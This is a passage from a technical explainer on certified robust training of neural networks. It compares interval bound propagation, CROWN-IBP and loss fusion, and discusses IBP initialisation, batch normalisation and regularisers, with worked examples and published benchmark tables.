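The lines for each unstable neuron depend on l and u, so the backward pass can't begin until those bounds are known. CROWN computes them by running a backward pass from each inner layer in turn, as if that layer were the output. CROWN-IBP gets them from an ordinary IBP pass from the input to the output, which bounds every neuron, and then runs a single backward pass from the margins. Both passes are differentiable almost everywhere, so the training program can compute gradients through the whole calculation, including the effect of the weights on l and u.

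In the two-neuron example this shortcut costs nothing. The hidden neurons are only one layer away from the input, where the interval rule is exact, so CROWN-IBP and full CROWN both give 0.2. Adding another layer shows what can be lost. Return to ε = 0.4, and let

v = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) + 1.5, m = 2.5 − ReLU(v).

The true range of v is [0.7, 2.3]. Full CROWN computes this range, which shows that the new neuron is always on, and obtains the true minimum margin, 0.2. IBP computes the range of v as [−0.1, 3.1]. CROWN-IBP has to use that range, so it treats the neuron as unstable and bounds its output from above by a line with slope 0.969 and intercept 0.097. Its backward pass still cancels x₁, and it obtains a lower bound of 0.175 on the margin. IBP alone gives a lower bound of 2.5 − 3.1 = −0.6.

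The loss is small here because the interval for v only just crosses zero. The upper line lies furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the gap is u|l|/(u − l). For an interval from −M to M the gap is M/2, so it grows in proportion to the interval's width. If the inner intervals of a deep network become very wide, the CROWN-IBP bound also becomes very loose, though usually less so than the interval bound. This may be why CROWN-IBP still raises ε gradually from zero, on the same kind of schedule as IBP.

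### The training loss and the handover

For every rival class, the two passes produce two lower bounds on the margin, one from IBP and one from CROWN-IBP. Zhang and colleagues combine them with a weight β between 0 and 1,

m̲_i = (1 − β)·m̲_i(IBP) + β·m̲_i(CROWN-IBP),

and use the result in the robust part of Gowal and colleagues' loss. The rest of that loss, including the weight κ, stays the same.

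A weighted average of the two bounds is still a valid lower bound on the true smallest margin, because both bounds are at or below that margin and their average never exceeds the larger of them. The robust part of the loss therefore remains an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

Averaging two separate losses would be sound as well, but it would give a looser bound, because the cross-entropy is a convex function of the margins. These are the values for the two-neuron example at ε = 0.6:

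| Bound | Lower bound on the margin | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP (β = 0) | −0.70 | 1.10 |
| Equal mixture (β = 0.5) | −0.25 | 0.83 |
| CROWN-IBP (β = 1) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| True worst case | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The average of the first and third losses is 0.85, slightly above the 0.83 that comes from averaging the margins.

During the ramp-up, β usually falls linearly from 1 to 0 while ε rises from 0 to ε_train. The mixed bound lies below the CROWN-IBP bound by 1 − β times the gap between the CROWN-IBP and IBP bounds. This is a tenth of the gap when the ramp-up is a tenth complete, and half of it at the midpoint. The network therefore trains partly on interval bounds throughout the ramp-up, before they receive full weight at the end.

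The interval term is needed because training on a tight bound alone does little to narrow the network's intervals. In the two-neuron example, lowering the weights on x₁ by t and raising the biases by t reduces the interval slack. At ε = 0.6, the CROWN-IBP bound improves from 0.2 to the true value of 0.3 as t rises from 0 to 1/3. Both neurons are then always on and the backward bound is exact, so raising t further doesn't improve it. But the interval bound is still −0.5 at that point and reaches 0.3 only at t = 1. Past t = 1/3, only the interval part of the loss has a gradient with respect to t.

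Zhang and colleagues let β fall all the way to 0 because they believe linear relaxation restricts the weights too much at large radii. The one exception in their main experiments was CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where earlier work with linear relaxation had done better than IBP. There they kept β at 1 throughout training and also used the CROWN-IBP bound to verify the finished network. They say they did not tune β on any dataset.

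### What the backward pass costs

In a network with L layers, n neurons in each inner layer and n_L outputs, an ordinary forward pass multiplies a vector of n numbers by an n × n matrix in each layer, so it takes on the order of Ln² operations. A backward bounding pass carries one row of coefficients for each quantity it bounds, so bounding the n_L outputs requires n_L rows and on the order of Ln²n_L operations.

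Full CROWN also has to bound the neurons of every inner layer. Each inner layer has n neurons, so the pass starts with n rows, and multiplying them by one weight matrix takes n³ operations. The pass from layer l goes back through about l earlier layers. Adding up these passes gives O(L²n³), and with the final pass from the outputs the total is

O(L²n³ + Ln²n_L) = O(Ln²(Ln + n_L)).

CROWN-IBP replaces all the inner passes with one IBP pass, which takes O(Ln²) time. Only the pass from the outputs remains, so the total is O(Ln²n_L). Full CROWN is slower than an ordinary forward pass by a factor on the order of Ln + n_L, and CROWN-IBP by a factor on the order of n_L. For seven layers, 1,000 neurons per layer and ten classes, these factors are about 7,000 and 10, ignoring constants.

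CROWN-IBP also saves computation in two ways that are not included in these formulas. First, training needs only lower bounds on the margins, so CROWN-IBP can skip the upper bounds that full CROWN also computes. Second, CROWN-IBP starts from the small matrix of the last layer and carries it back through convolutional layers with transposed convolutions, which graphics cards run quickly. Existing programs for full CROWN unfold at least one convolutional layer into a much larger matrix or use sparse matrices, because multiplying the weight matrices of two convolutional layers has no fast equivalent on a graphics card.

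Zhang and colleagues timed complete training runs on twelve networks. They used one graphics card for most of them and four for the two largest. These are six of the results:

| Dataset and network | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Convex adversarial polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two small convolutional layers | 4 min | 6 min | 28 min |
| MNIST, three wide convolutional layers | 17 min | 61 min | 45 h |
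| MNIST, largest network | 63 min | 93 min | not measured |
| CIFAR-10, two small convolutional layers | 12 min | 19 min | 40 min |
| CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 23 min | 69 min | 14 h |
| CIFAR-10, largest network | 11 h | 25 h | not measured |

Across all twelve networks, CROWN-IBP took about 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as IBP. The convex adversarial polytope took between 3 and 156 times as long, even with random projections that estimate its bounds from 50 samples. On another small MNIST network, the polytope method was eight times slower than CROWN-IBP and used four times as much memory.

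The slowdown from CROWN-IBP stays well below the theoretical factor of ten partly because the method computes the backward pass only during the ramp-up. For the largest networks, the ramp-up in the published schedules lasts for 50 of 200 passes through the MNIST data and 1,600 of 3,200 through CIFAR-10. If the timed runs followed those schedules, a pass through the data with the backward bound took roughly three times as long as one with IBP alone. Zhang and colleagues also note that the backward pass uses the graphics card more efficiently because it gives the card more arithmetic to do at a time.

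### Removing the dependence on the number of classes

A factor of n_L is acceptable for ten classes but not for hundreds. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, removed it with a technique they call loss fusion. They released it in auto_LiRPA, an open-source library that computes linear bounds automatically. (LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis.)

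Before auto_LiRPA, researchers had to derive and program linear bounds by hand for each kind of network. The library treats a network as a graph of elementary operations and has a bounding rule for each kind. Its backward pass processes an operation only after every later operation that uses its result, and sums the coefficients from all of them. Deep learning software computes gradients on the same principle. This extends the method to networks whose layers branch and rejoin, so Xu and colleagues could train DenseNet and ResNeXt image classifiers, as well as text classifiers, with linear bounds. They call their general version of CROWN-IBP "IBP+Backward" and consider it the most efficient for training among the combinations they describe.

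Loss fusion starts from the observation that training doesn't need a separate bound for every margin. The cross-entropy is ln S, with

S = 1 + Σ exp(−m_i),

so an upper bound on S is enough. The exponential is convex, and on any interval it lies below the line through its end points. Replacing each exponential by such a line turns S into a single linear function of the margins. The backward pass then carries one row of coefficients to the input, however many classes there are. Since the logarithm is an increasing function, the logarithm of the resulting bound on S is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The cost falls from n_L times that of a forward pass to a constant multiple of it.

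The line above each exponential depends on the range of its margin, which the program computes with IBP. Xu and colleagues prove that, for given margin ranges, the fused bound is at least as tight as the one obtained by putting the lower ends of those ranges directly into the cross-entropy. When the ranges come from IBP, this compares loss fusion with the IBP loss, not with a separate backward bound for every class. Loss fusion can be looser than separate backward bounds, as it is in the two-neuron example. At ε = 0.6, IBP puts the margin between −0.7 and 3.7. Combining the line above the exponential over that range with the adaptive ReLU lines gives a loss bound of 0.96, which is better than IBP's 1.10 but well above the 0.60 from bounding the margin first. (Loss fusion saves no computation in this example because there is only one rival class.) Xu and colleagues also suggest setting the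 slope of every lower ReLU line to 0 when training with loss fusion, because this rules out a result worse than IBP's. In the example, the bound would then be 1.10, the same as IBP's.

They measured time and memory on four graphics cards, with the same batch size for every method on a given dataset. Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The table gives seconds per pass through the training data, followed by memory:

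| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | IBP | Separate backward bounds | Loss fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, seven-layer convolutional | 12 s, 4 GB | 22 s, 7 GB | 56 s, 21 GB | 33 s, 10 GB |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | 15 s, 5 GB | 32 s, 11 GB | 133 s, 44 GB | 56 s, 19 GB |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 22 s, 7 GB | 54 s, 17 GB | out of memory | 91 s, 28 GB |
| Tiny-ImageNet, seven-layer convolutional | 57 s, 4 GB | 112 s, 7 GB | out of memory | 163 s, 11 GB |
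| Tiny-ImageNet, WideResNet | 133 s, 11 GB | 408 s, 24 GB | out of memory | 636 s, 39 GB |

Training with loss fusion took about 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as training with IBP on all eight timed combinations of dataset and network. Training with separate backward bounds ran out of memory on every Tiny-ImageNet network.

Loss fusion made it possible to train with linear bounds on datasets with many classes. On Tiny-ImageNet at ε = 1/255, the best network of Xu and colleagues had a verified error of 84.14% and a standard error of 72.18%. On ImageNet with 1,000 classes and images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, they reached a verified error of 91.27% at the same radius, with a standard error of 83.77%. Gowal and colleagues had already done certified training on reduced ImageNet images with 1,000 classes, using only interval bounds, and reached a verified error of 93.87%.

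These results were soon surpassed, and training was slow because of the number of steps as well as the time each one took. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* that the CIFAR-10 recipe of Xu and colleagues took 2,000 passes through the training data, 900 of them before ε reached its final value. Shi and colleagues went back to plain interval bounds, changed the initial weights, the normalisation and the regularisation, and reached a verified error of 82.36% on Tiny-ImageNet in 80 passes.

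## The view that the starting weights are at fault

Shi and colleagues attribute certified training's need for ramp-ups of hundreds or even thousands of passes through the data to two faults in the networks. First, researchers had chosen the starting weights by rules designed for ordinary training, which make the intervals explode before training begins. Second, neurons come to be off for every image in the box during training. On this view, a long ramp-up is mostly a slow way of finding better starting weights. Their method keeps plain interval bounds and adds new starting weights, batch normalisation in every layer, and two penalties that apply during the ramp-up.

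### How fast intervals grow in an untrained network

The interval rule computes the width of a neuron's interval by multiplying each input's width by the absolute value of its weight and adding the results. If each neuron in a layer receives n inputs, and the weights are random and independent of the input widths, the expected width is n·E|W| times that of an input, where E|W| is the average absolute value of a weight. In a convolutional layer, n is the number of positions in the filter times the number of input channels.

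The inputs come out of a ReLU, which on average halves the width. To see why, take an interval with centre c and radius r, together with its mirror image, which has centre −c and the same radius. Random weights that are symmetric about zero produce both equally often. After the ReLU their widths are

ReLU(c + r) − ReLU(c − r) and ReLU(−c + r) − ReLU(−c − r).

For any number a, ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a, so these two widths add up to (c + r) + (r − c) = 2r. Before the ReLU they added up to 4r, so the pair has lost exactly half. Combining the two steps gives what Shi and colleagues call the difference gain,

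(n/2)·E|W|,

the factor by which the expected width grows from one layer to the next. The first layer has no ReLU before it, so it widens the intervals by twice this amount.

Zhang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues had used a rule that Shi and colleagues call Xavier initialisation. Its published gain is √n/4, which matches weights spread uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n. Such weights have an average absolute value of 1/(2√n), and (n/2)·1/(2√n) = √n/4. (The textbook version of Xavier also takes the number of outputs into account, and when that number equals n its gain is √3 times larger.) Shi and colleagues compared the rule with several others on a seven-layer convolutional network:

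| Starting weights | n = 27 | n = 576 | n = 1,152 | n = 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xavier, uniform | 1.30 | 6.00 | 8.48 | 45.25 |
| Orthogonal, used by Gowal and colleagues | 2.09 | 9.58 | 13.54 | 72.22 |
| Kaiming, normal | 2.93 | 13.54 | 19.15 | 102.13 |
| IBP initialisation | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input channels has n = 576 and a gain of 6, so five such layers make the intervals about 7,800 times as wide. The seven-layer network also contains a fully connected layer with 32,768 inputs. The product of the gains of all its hidden layers, with the first gain doubled, is about 300,000, so the intervals become about 300,000 times as wide as at the input.

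Kaiming initialisation adapts Xavier initialisation to ReLU networks. It uses larger weights to make up for the part of the signal that the ReLU removes, which helps ordinary training but makes the intervals grow faster.

### Weights that keep the width constant

The remedy is to choose weights whose gain is 1. For a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average absolute value is σ√(2/π). Setting (n/2)·σ√(2/π) = 1 gives

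σ = √(2π)/n.

Shi and colleagues call this IBP initialisation. The standard deviation is proportional to 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n, so the weights in large layers are much smaller. They are between five and six times smaller than the Xavier weights in the table at n = 576, and about 42 times smaller at n = 32,768.

Residual networks need a correction because they add a layer's output to its input. If both have intervals of the same width, the sum has intervals twice as wide. Shi and colleagues suggest halving the weights that follow each such addition.

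### Width relative to the signal

IBP initialisation controls the absolute width of the intervals, but an interval can certify an image only if it is narrow compared with the differences between the network's outputs. Shi and colleagues do not calculate how their initialisation affects the ratio of width to these differences, but their formulas imply that it stays almost unchanged.

If all biases are zero, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number c multiplies every later value in the network, and both ends of every later interval, by c, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). Smaller weights therefore shrink the signal and the intervals by the same factor.

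How fast the ratio grows also follows. From one layer to the next, the standard deviation of the clean signal changes by a factor of σ√(n/2). With normal weights, the interval width changes by (n/2)·σ√(2/π). Dividing the width's factor by the signal's factor gives

√(n/π),

and σ has cancelled. At n = 576 the intervals grow 13.5 times faster than the signal in every layer. Over five such layers, the changes are:

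| Starting weights | Interval width | Clean signal | Width relative to signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, ±1/√n | × 7,776 | × 0.011 | × 686,000 |
| Kaiming, normal | × 455,000 | × 1 | × 455,000 |
| IBP initialisation | × 1 | × 0.0000022 | × 455,000 |

The ratio is somewhat higher for the uniform weights because a uniform distribution has a larger average absolute value than a normal one with the same standard deviation. The difference comes from the shape of the distribution, not the size of the weights.

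Mao and colleagues prove a closely related result for the ratio of the true output radius to the interval radius. In a random network of two linear layers with n neurons between them, the ratio of the expected radii is about √(π/(2n)), or 0.056 for n = 500, whatever the variance of the weights. With a ReLU between the layers, the ratio approaches √(π/n) as n grows, which is the reciprocal of the growth factor above. In linear networks, it falls at least exponentially with depth. They point out that rescaling the weights as Shi and colleagues propose therefore cannot tighten the bounds by this measure.

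IBP initialisation keeps the loss in a workable range. With Xavier weights, the bounds on an untrained network's margins can run into the thousands at the full radius, and the robust loss is then equally large. With IBP initialisation, all the bounds stay close to zero, and the loss of a ten-class network stays close to ln 10 (about 2.3), the value it would have if the network gave every class the same score. However, the clean signal is so weak that this loss depends on the network's prediction as little as it does with Xavier weights. Only a smaller ε narrows the intervals relative to the signal, so the new weights cannot replace a ramp-up, and Shi and colleagues kept one.

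Shi and colleagues were aware of part of this problem. They warn that the gain must not be much smaller than 1, because the signal could vanish, and they prove that the variance of the interval end points does not vanish with depth. But the size of those end points comes from the perturbation. In the same appendix, they note that the variance of the clean signal can shrink from layer to layer. By their formula, each layer multiplies it by π/n, so at n = 576 a single layer removes more than 99% of it.

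### A convergence theorem for wide networks

The same growth limits what researchers have been able to prove about IBP training. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give the first proof that gradient-based training on interval bounds can succeed from random weights. They consider a network with one hidden layer of m neurons,

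f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_r ReLU(w_r · x),

which separates two classes. Each a_r is +1 or −1 at random and stays fixed. The weights w_r start from a standard normal distribution, and training adjusts only these, by gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the logistic loss.

The theorem assumes that every input value lies between ε and 1, that the length of each input vector is bounded away from zero, and that no permitted perturbation can make two training examples parallel. It also requires ε to be below a limit that shrinks as the input dimension and the number of training examples grow, and m to be large enough for that ε. Under these conditions, with high probability, the robust loss falls exponentially during training, and training reaches a point where the interval bounds certify every training example.

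The proof tracks a matrix that describes how a training step on one example changes the margin bounds of the others. As long as the weights stay close to their starting values, the matrix's smallest eigenvalue stays above a fixed positive number, and the loss keeps falling. In a wider network, each neuron's weights have to move less, so the proof can guarantee this for a training time proportional to √m. In ordinary training, making the network wide enough therefore always solves the problem.

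IBP training is different because its initial loss also grows with the width, m. The random network's clean output stays about the same size as m grows, but the interval around it widens in proportion to √m·ε. The time needed to reduce the loss therefore grows as fast as the time the proof allows. If ε is above the limit, the time needed exceeds the time allowed at every width, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

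Wang and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell the digits 2 and 5 apart, with ε fixed throughout. At ε = 0.04, the robust training error was still far from zero with 80,000 hidden neurons, the most their graphics card's memory could hold. At larger radii the error stayed near 50%, which is no better than guessing. Gowal and colleagues had trained useful MNIST networks at ε = 0.4, but they used more layers and ramped up ε during training. The theorem doesn't cover additional layers, a ramp-up or test images. It is best read as support for the claim that the starting point matters, since the obstacle in the proof is the loss of the untrained network.

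### Why neurons switch off

The second fault that Shi and colleagues identify appears after training starts. A ReLU keeps the full width of an active neuron's interval (one that is on throughout the box), but it outputs [0, 0] for an inactive neuron (one that is off throughout the box), which adds nothing to the width of later intervals. Switching a neuron off is therefore an easy way to reduce the interval loss.

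An inactive neuron carries no information about the image, and its gradient is zero, so training on that image can't switch it back on. Nearly all neurons are unstable at the start, and most become either active or inactive during training. Without batch normalisation, far more become inactive than active, and Shi and colleagues found that this imbalance was worse with a shorter ramp-up. Increasing ε more slowly therefore seems to leave more neurons in use, which is a second benefit of long schedules.

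### Batch normalisation in every layer

Batch normalisation is a standard component of image classifiers. For each neuron (or each channel of a convolutional layer), it subtracts the mean μ of the values in the current batch of images, divides by their standard deviation s, multiplies by a learned number a, and adds a learned number b. Shi and colleagues compute μ and s from the unperturbed images and apply the same operation to both ends of the interval:

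l' = a(l − μ)/s + b, u' = a(u − μ)/s + b.

(If a is negative, the two ends swap.) Earlier certified networks used batch normalisation in only some layers or in none. The seven-layer network of Xu and colleagues, for instance, had it after the convolutions but not after the hidden fully connected layer.

Subtracting the mean moves the values back towards zero, so that a neuron tends to be on for some images and off for others. Shi and colleagues also tested the subtraction and the division separately, on the seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

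| Normalisation | Active neurons | Inactive neurons | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 90.6% | 57.36% | 69.91% |
| Mean only | 13.5% | 84.7% | 55.36% | 68.07% |
| Standard deviation only | 16.9% | 80.4% | 54.41% | 67.78% |
| Both | 21.3% | 75.9% | 51.72% | 65.58% |

Dividing by the standard deviation balances the neurons even more than subtracting the mean does, but its effect is harder to explain. Shi and colleagues conjecture that the division makes the problem easier to optimise, so that training relies less on switching neurons off.

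Shi and colleagues acknowledge that batch normalisation also interferes with the new starting weights. IBP initialisation makes the clean values small, so s is below 1 and dividing by it widens the intervals again. If a layer's weights shrink by some factor, s shrinks by the same factor, and the division restores both the signal and the intervals to their former size. The scale of the hidden weights therefore makes almost no difference to an untrained network with batch normalisation after every hidden layer.

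Yet Shi and colleagues measured a large difference early in training. During the first pass through CIFAR-10, the intervals in the last hidden layer were about 12 million times as wide as the input intervals with the usual starting weights, and about 100,000 times as wide with IBP initialisation, assuming the reported logarithms are natural. Within a few passes, the gap had shrunk to a factor of about two. Shi and colleagues present these measurements as evidence that batch normalisation does not cancel the benefit of their starting weights.

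One possible reason the new weights help is that training can replace them quickly. The first step of the Adam optimiser changes each weight by about the learning rate, here 0.0005, regardless of its size. In the layer with 32,768 inputs, that change is more than six times the weights' standard deviation under IBP initialisation, but only about a sixth of their standard deviation under the Xavier rule. The smaller IBP weights would therefore lose their random pattern almost at once, along with the wide intervals it causes.

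### Two penalties during the ramp-up

Starting weights affect only the beginning of training, so Shi and colleagues added two regularisers, extra terms in the loss that discourage wide intervals and unbalanced neurons while ε is rising. In a network with m hidden layers, let D_i be the average interval width in layer i over the current batch, measured before the ReLU, and let D_0 be the width at the input. The tightness term is

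L_tight = (1/(τm)) Σ max(0, τ − D_0/D_i),

where the sum runs over the hidden layers and τ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. They set τ = 0.5, so a layer incurs a penalty only when its intervals are more than twice as wide as those at the input.

Each term of this sum levels off as the intervals grow. When D_i is 1,000 times D_0, halving the width changes D_0/D_i only from 0.001 to 0.002, so the term has little gradient in the layers where the intervals have grown most. This may be why the regulariser works better together with IBP initialisation. In Shi and colleagues' training curves, the tightness term fell faster in the early passes when they used both.

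The balance term compares what active and inactive neurons contribute to the mean and the variance of a layer. With c_j for the centre of neuron j's interval and c̄ for the average centre in the layer, the two ratios are

A_i = Σ_active c_j / (−Σ_inactive c_j),

B_i = Σ_active (c_j − c̄)² / Σ_inactive (c_j − c̄)².

Both are positive, and a value of 1 means perfect balance. The term is

L_relu = (1/(τm)) Σ [max(0, τ − min(A_i, 1/A_i)) + max(0, τ − min(B_i, 1/B_i))].

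With τ = 0.5, the penalty is zero while both ratios stay between one half and two. A few strongly positive neurons can balance many weakly negative ones, so the penalty does not require equal numbers of active and inactive neurons. This would explain why three quarters of the neurons are still inactive in the best networks.

The full loss is

L = L_rob + λ(L_tight + L_relu), with λ = λ₀(1 − ε/ε_train),

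where L_rob is the interval loss alone, without the separate term for clean images that Gowal and colleagues used. The penalties fade out during the ramp-up and have no effect afterwards. Shi and colleagues used λ₀ = 0.5 for all their main results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 0.1 on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 they also tried values from 0.1 to 2, and the average verified error stayed between 65.4% and 66.9%.

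### Results with short schedules

On CIFAR-10, the schedule has one pass at ε = 0, a ramp-up of 80 passes, and 79 passes at the full radius. During the first quarter of the ramp-up, ε grows exponentially, which keeps it small for longer, and then it grows linearly. Training uses Adam with batches of 128 images, and the learning rate drops to a fifth of its value after pass 120 and again after pass 140.

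The table compares the seven-layer network's results with earlier published results. Every verified error is calculated from interval bounds alone. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the figures for the short schedules are averages over five runs.

| Dataset and ε_test | Method | Passes | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | Zhang and colleagues | 200 | 2.17% | 12.06% |
| | IBP with full batch normalisation | 70 | 2.59% | 12.03% |
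| | Shi and colleagues | 70 | 2.33% | 11.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Zhang and colleagues | 3,200 | 54.02% | 66.94% |
| | Xu and colleagues | 2,000 | 53.71% | 66.62% |
| | IBP with full batch normalisation | 160 | 53.80% | 67.01% |
| | Shi and colleagues | 160 | 51.72% | 65.58% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | Xu and colleagues | 800 | 72.18% | 84.14% |
| | IBP with full batch normalisation | 80 | 74.68% | 82.84% |
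| | Shi and colleagues | 80 | 74.29% | 82.36% |

Shi and colleagues present the best of their five CIFAR-10 runs, with a verified error of 65.03%, as their main result because earlier papers had reported single runs. The best of five has an advantage over a single run, so their average of 65.58% is the fairer figure. That average is still about one percentage point lower than Xu and colleagues' error, with less than a tenth as many passes over the training data. Training took about two hours and forty minutes on one graphics card, while Shi and colleagues estimate that Xu and colleagues' recipe takes about 58 card-hours.

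Most of the time saving does not depend on the new weights and penalties. Plain IBP with batch normalisation in every layer nearly matches the older CIFAR-10 results in 160 passes, and on Tiny-ImageNet it beats the older verified error by 1.3 points in 80 passes. The rest of the recipe improves the Tiny-ImageNet result by another half a point, apparently based on single runs. The Tiny-ImageNet network also misclassifies more clean images than Xu and colleagues' network, so it is better only in the share of images it can certify.

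The improvement over plain IBP holds at other radii. On CIFAR-10, the verified error falls from 48.75% to 47.15% at 2/255 and from 76.36% to 75.52% at 16/255. But at 2/255, Shi and colleagues got 43.61% from a version of CROWN-IBP that never switches to interval bounds, so better starting conditions did not remove linear relaxation's advantage at that radius.

*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) describes the 160-pass setup as widely adopted in certified training. Its experiments use IBP initialisation where interval bounds matter, and PyTorch's default starting weights for most networks trained only on attacks.

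### What each part contributes

Shi and colleagues also trained the seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with parts of the recipe removed, five times in each case. The table gives the average verified error and its standard deviation:

| Batch normalisation | IBP initialisation | Penalties | 70 passes | 160 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | none | 70.18 ± 0.18% | 69.43 ± 0.28% |
| convolutions only | no | none | 71.12 ± 0.42% | 69.21 ± 0.30% |
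| every layer | no | none | 69.88 ± 0.10% | 67.01 ± 0.29% |
| every layer | yes | none | 69.60 ± 0.35% | 67.63 ± 0.34% |
| every layer | yes | tightness | 68.96 ± 0.49% | 66.74 ± 0.20% |
| every layer | yes | balance | 69.38 ± 0.23% | 66.46 ± 0.44% |
| every layer | no | both | 69.29 ± 0.28% | 66.34 ± 0.38% |
| every layer | yes | both | 68.81 ± 0.24% | 65.58 ± 0.32% |

With 160 passes, the whole recipe lowers the verified error by almost four points, of which batch normalisation accounts for 2.4. Nearly all of those 2.4 points come from adding it to the one fully connected layer that Xu and colleagues had left without it. This layer has by far the most inputs and so the largest difference gain, although the experiment doesn't show whether that is the reason.

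The new weights help only in combination with the penalties, where they lower the error by a further 0.8 points in the longer schedule. When they are added to batch normalisation without the penalties, the error rises by 0.6 points in the longer schedule and falls in the shorter one by an amount within the variation between runs. Shi and colleagues suggest that the weaker signal harms the early ramp-up, when ε is small and the task is close to ordinary training. But batch normalisation should restore that signal, so this can't be the whole explanation.

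When Shi and colleagues switched plain IBP from Xavier to Kaiming weights, the verified error rose from 67.01% to 68.07%, which they take as confirmation that a larger difference gain is harmful. But IBP initialisation, with a gain of 1, also did worse than the Xavier weights in the same setting, so the difference gain does not predict which starting weights train best, at least in a seven-layer network with batch normalisation throughout. Shi and colleagues expect IBP initialisation to matter more in deeper networks, and on Tiny-ImageNet they found that a ResNeXt reached lower training errors with it, especially early in training.

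The penalties and batch normalisation also depend on each other. In the earlier comparison of normalisation methods, the network without normalisation had a verified error of 69.91%, no better than the 69.43% of plain IBP with none of the additions. That network apparently had the new weights and both penalties, since the last row of the comparison matches the full recipe. Shi and colleagues explain that without normalisation, training can satisfy the tightness penalty by making all the network's values small. This rescaling leaves the relative width of the intervals unchanged.

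Shi and colleagues also tried the recipe on CROWN-IBP. Batch normalisation in every layer lowered its verified error on CIFAR-10 from 68.02% to 66.93% without loss fusion, and from 76.11% to 68.8% with it. The new starting weights and the penalties made no significant difference. They suggest this is because the linear bounds are already tighter early in training, and because those bounds are exact for active neurons as well as inactive ones, so training is less likely to switch neurons off. Even without the penalties, about 19% of the neurons in their CROWN-IBP network were active, more than in their improved IBP network under the same settings.

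## How sensitive interval training is, and whether CROWN-IBP cures it

Gowal and colleagues describe IBP as "fast and stable", but a year later Zhang and colleagues call it unstable and hard to tune. Both groups have evidence, but they tested different things. Gowal and colleagues repeated training with the same settings but new random initial weights. Zhang and colleagues changed the network, the length of the ramp-up and κ, the weight of the ordinary loss. A training method can give nearly the same result across repeats of a well-tuned run and still fail when a setting changes.

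### Repeating a run

Gowal and colleagues based their claim that IBP gives stable results on ten training runs of the large MNIST network. They plotted accuracy on clean images and under PGD attacks at ε = 0.3 as training progressed, but neither measure is calculated from the interval bounds.

Their ablation at ε = 0.4 is a better test because it gives the verified error of ten runs for each network size. With the full recipe, the middle half of the results spans less than one percentage point for the large and medium networks, but ranges from 23.10% to 26.63% for the small one. Changing only the starting weights can therefore shift the small network's verified error by several points, even on the tuned schedule.

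Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test of CROWN-IBP, training ten small MNIST networks five times each. At ε = 0.4, the standard deviation of the verified error ranged from 0.04 to 0.7 points across the networks. If the results for the small IBP network follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 2.6 points. This suggests CROWN-IBP varies less between runs, but the networks and schedules differ, and Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the test with IBP.

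### Changing the network and the schedule

For their main stability study, Zhang and colleagues designed 20 convolutional networks and used 18 of them on MNIST and 17 on CIFAR-10. They chose networks small enough to train on one graphics card within a few hours, so they could try many combinations of settings.

They tried ramp-ups of 10, 15, 30 and 60 passes on MNIST, where training lasted 100 passes, and of 30, 60, 90 and 120 on CIFAR-10, where it lasted 200. They also tried three settings for κ, which either stayed at 0 throughout, fell from 1 to 0, or fell from 1 to 0.5. Instead of reporting only the best network, they gave the best, median and worst verified error over all networks in a group. These are some of the results for the longest ramp-ups, with every error computed from interval bounds:

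| Dataset, radius and networks | κ | IBP: best / median / worst | CROWN-IBP: best / median / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3, ten small | 0 | 10.54% / 12.02% / 20.47% | 8.87% / 11.29% / 16.83% |
| MNIST, 0.4, ten small | 0 | 16.72% / 18.89% / 37.42% | 15.38% / 18.57% / 24.56% |
| MNIST, 0.4, eight medium | 0 | 15.17% / 16.54% / 18.98% | 12.96% / 13.43% / 14.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, nine small | 0 | 72.07% / 73.34% / 73.88% | 71.28% / 72.15% / 73.66% |
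| CIFAR-10, 8/255, eight medium | 0 | 72.75% / 73.23% / 73.82% | 70.79% / 71.61% / 72.29% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, eight medium | 1 to 0.5 | 74.84% / 75.59% / 97.93% | 73.48% / 74.69% / 76.66% |

For the small MNIST networks at ε = 0.4, the medians for IBP and CROWN-IBP differ by only 0.3 points, while the worst results differ by almost 13, so the choice of method matters mainly for the least suitable networks. Some of the spread comes from the networks' different capacities, since the best and worst CROWN-IBP results are also nine points apart.

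The worst IBP result on CIFAR-10 is a clearer failure. With κ falling from 1 to 0.5, the medians of the two methods differ by less than a point, but one medium IBP network had a verified error of 97.93%. Its intervals certified only about 2% of the test images. The network had still learned to classify, since it misclassified 54.12% of clean images, about the same as the median IBP network. This can happen when κ ends at 0.5 because half the weight stays on the ordinary loss, which training can keep lowering without making progress on the interval loss.

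With κ = 0, all eight medium networks trained successfully, including the architecture that had failed. The failure therefore came from the combination of architecture and κ, or from unlucky starting weights. The study can't separate these causes because it apparently includes only one run of each combination.

On the medium MNIST networks at ε = 0.4, the worst CROWN-IBP network did better than the best IBP network. None of the IBP runs failed, so preventing failures cannot explain CROWN-IBP's lead of about three points.

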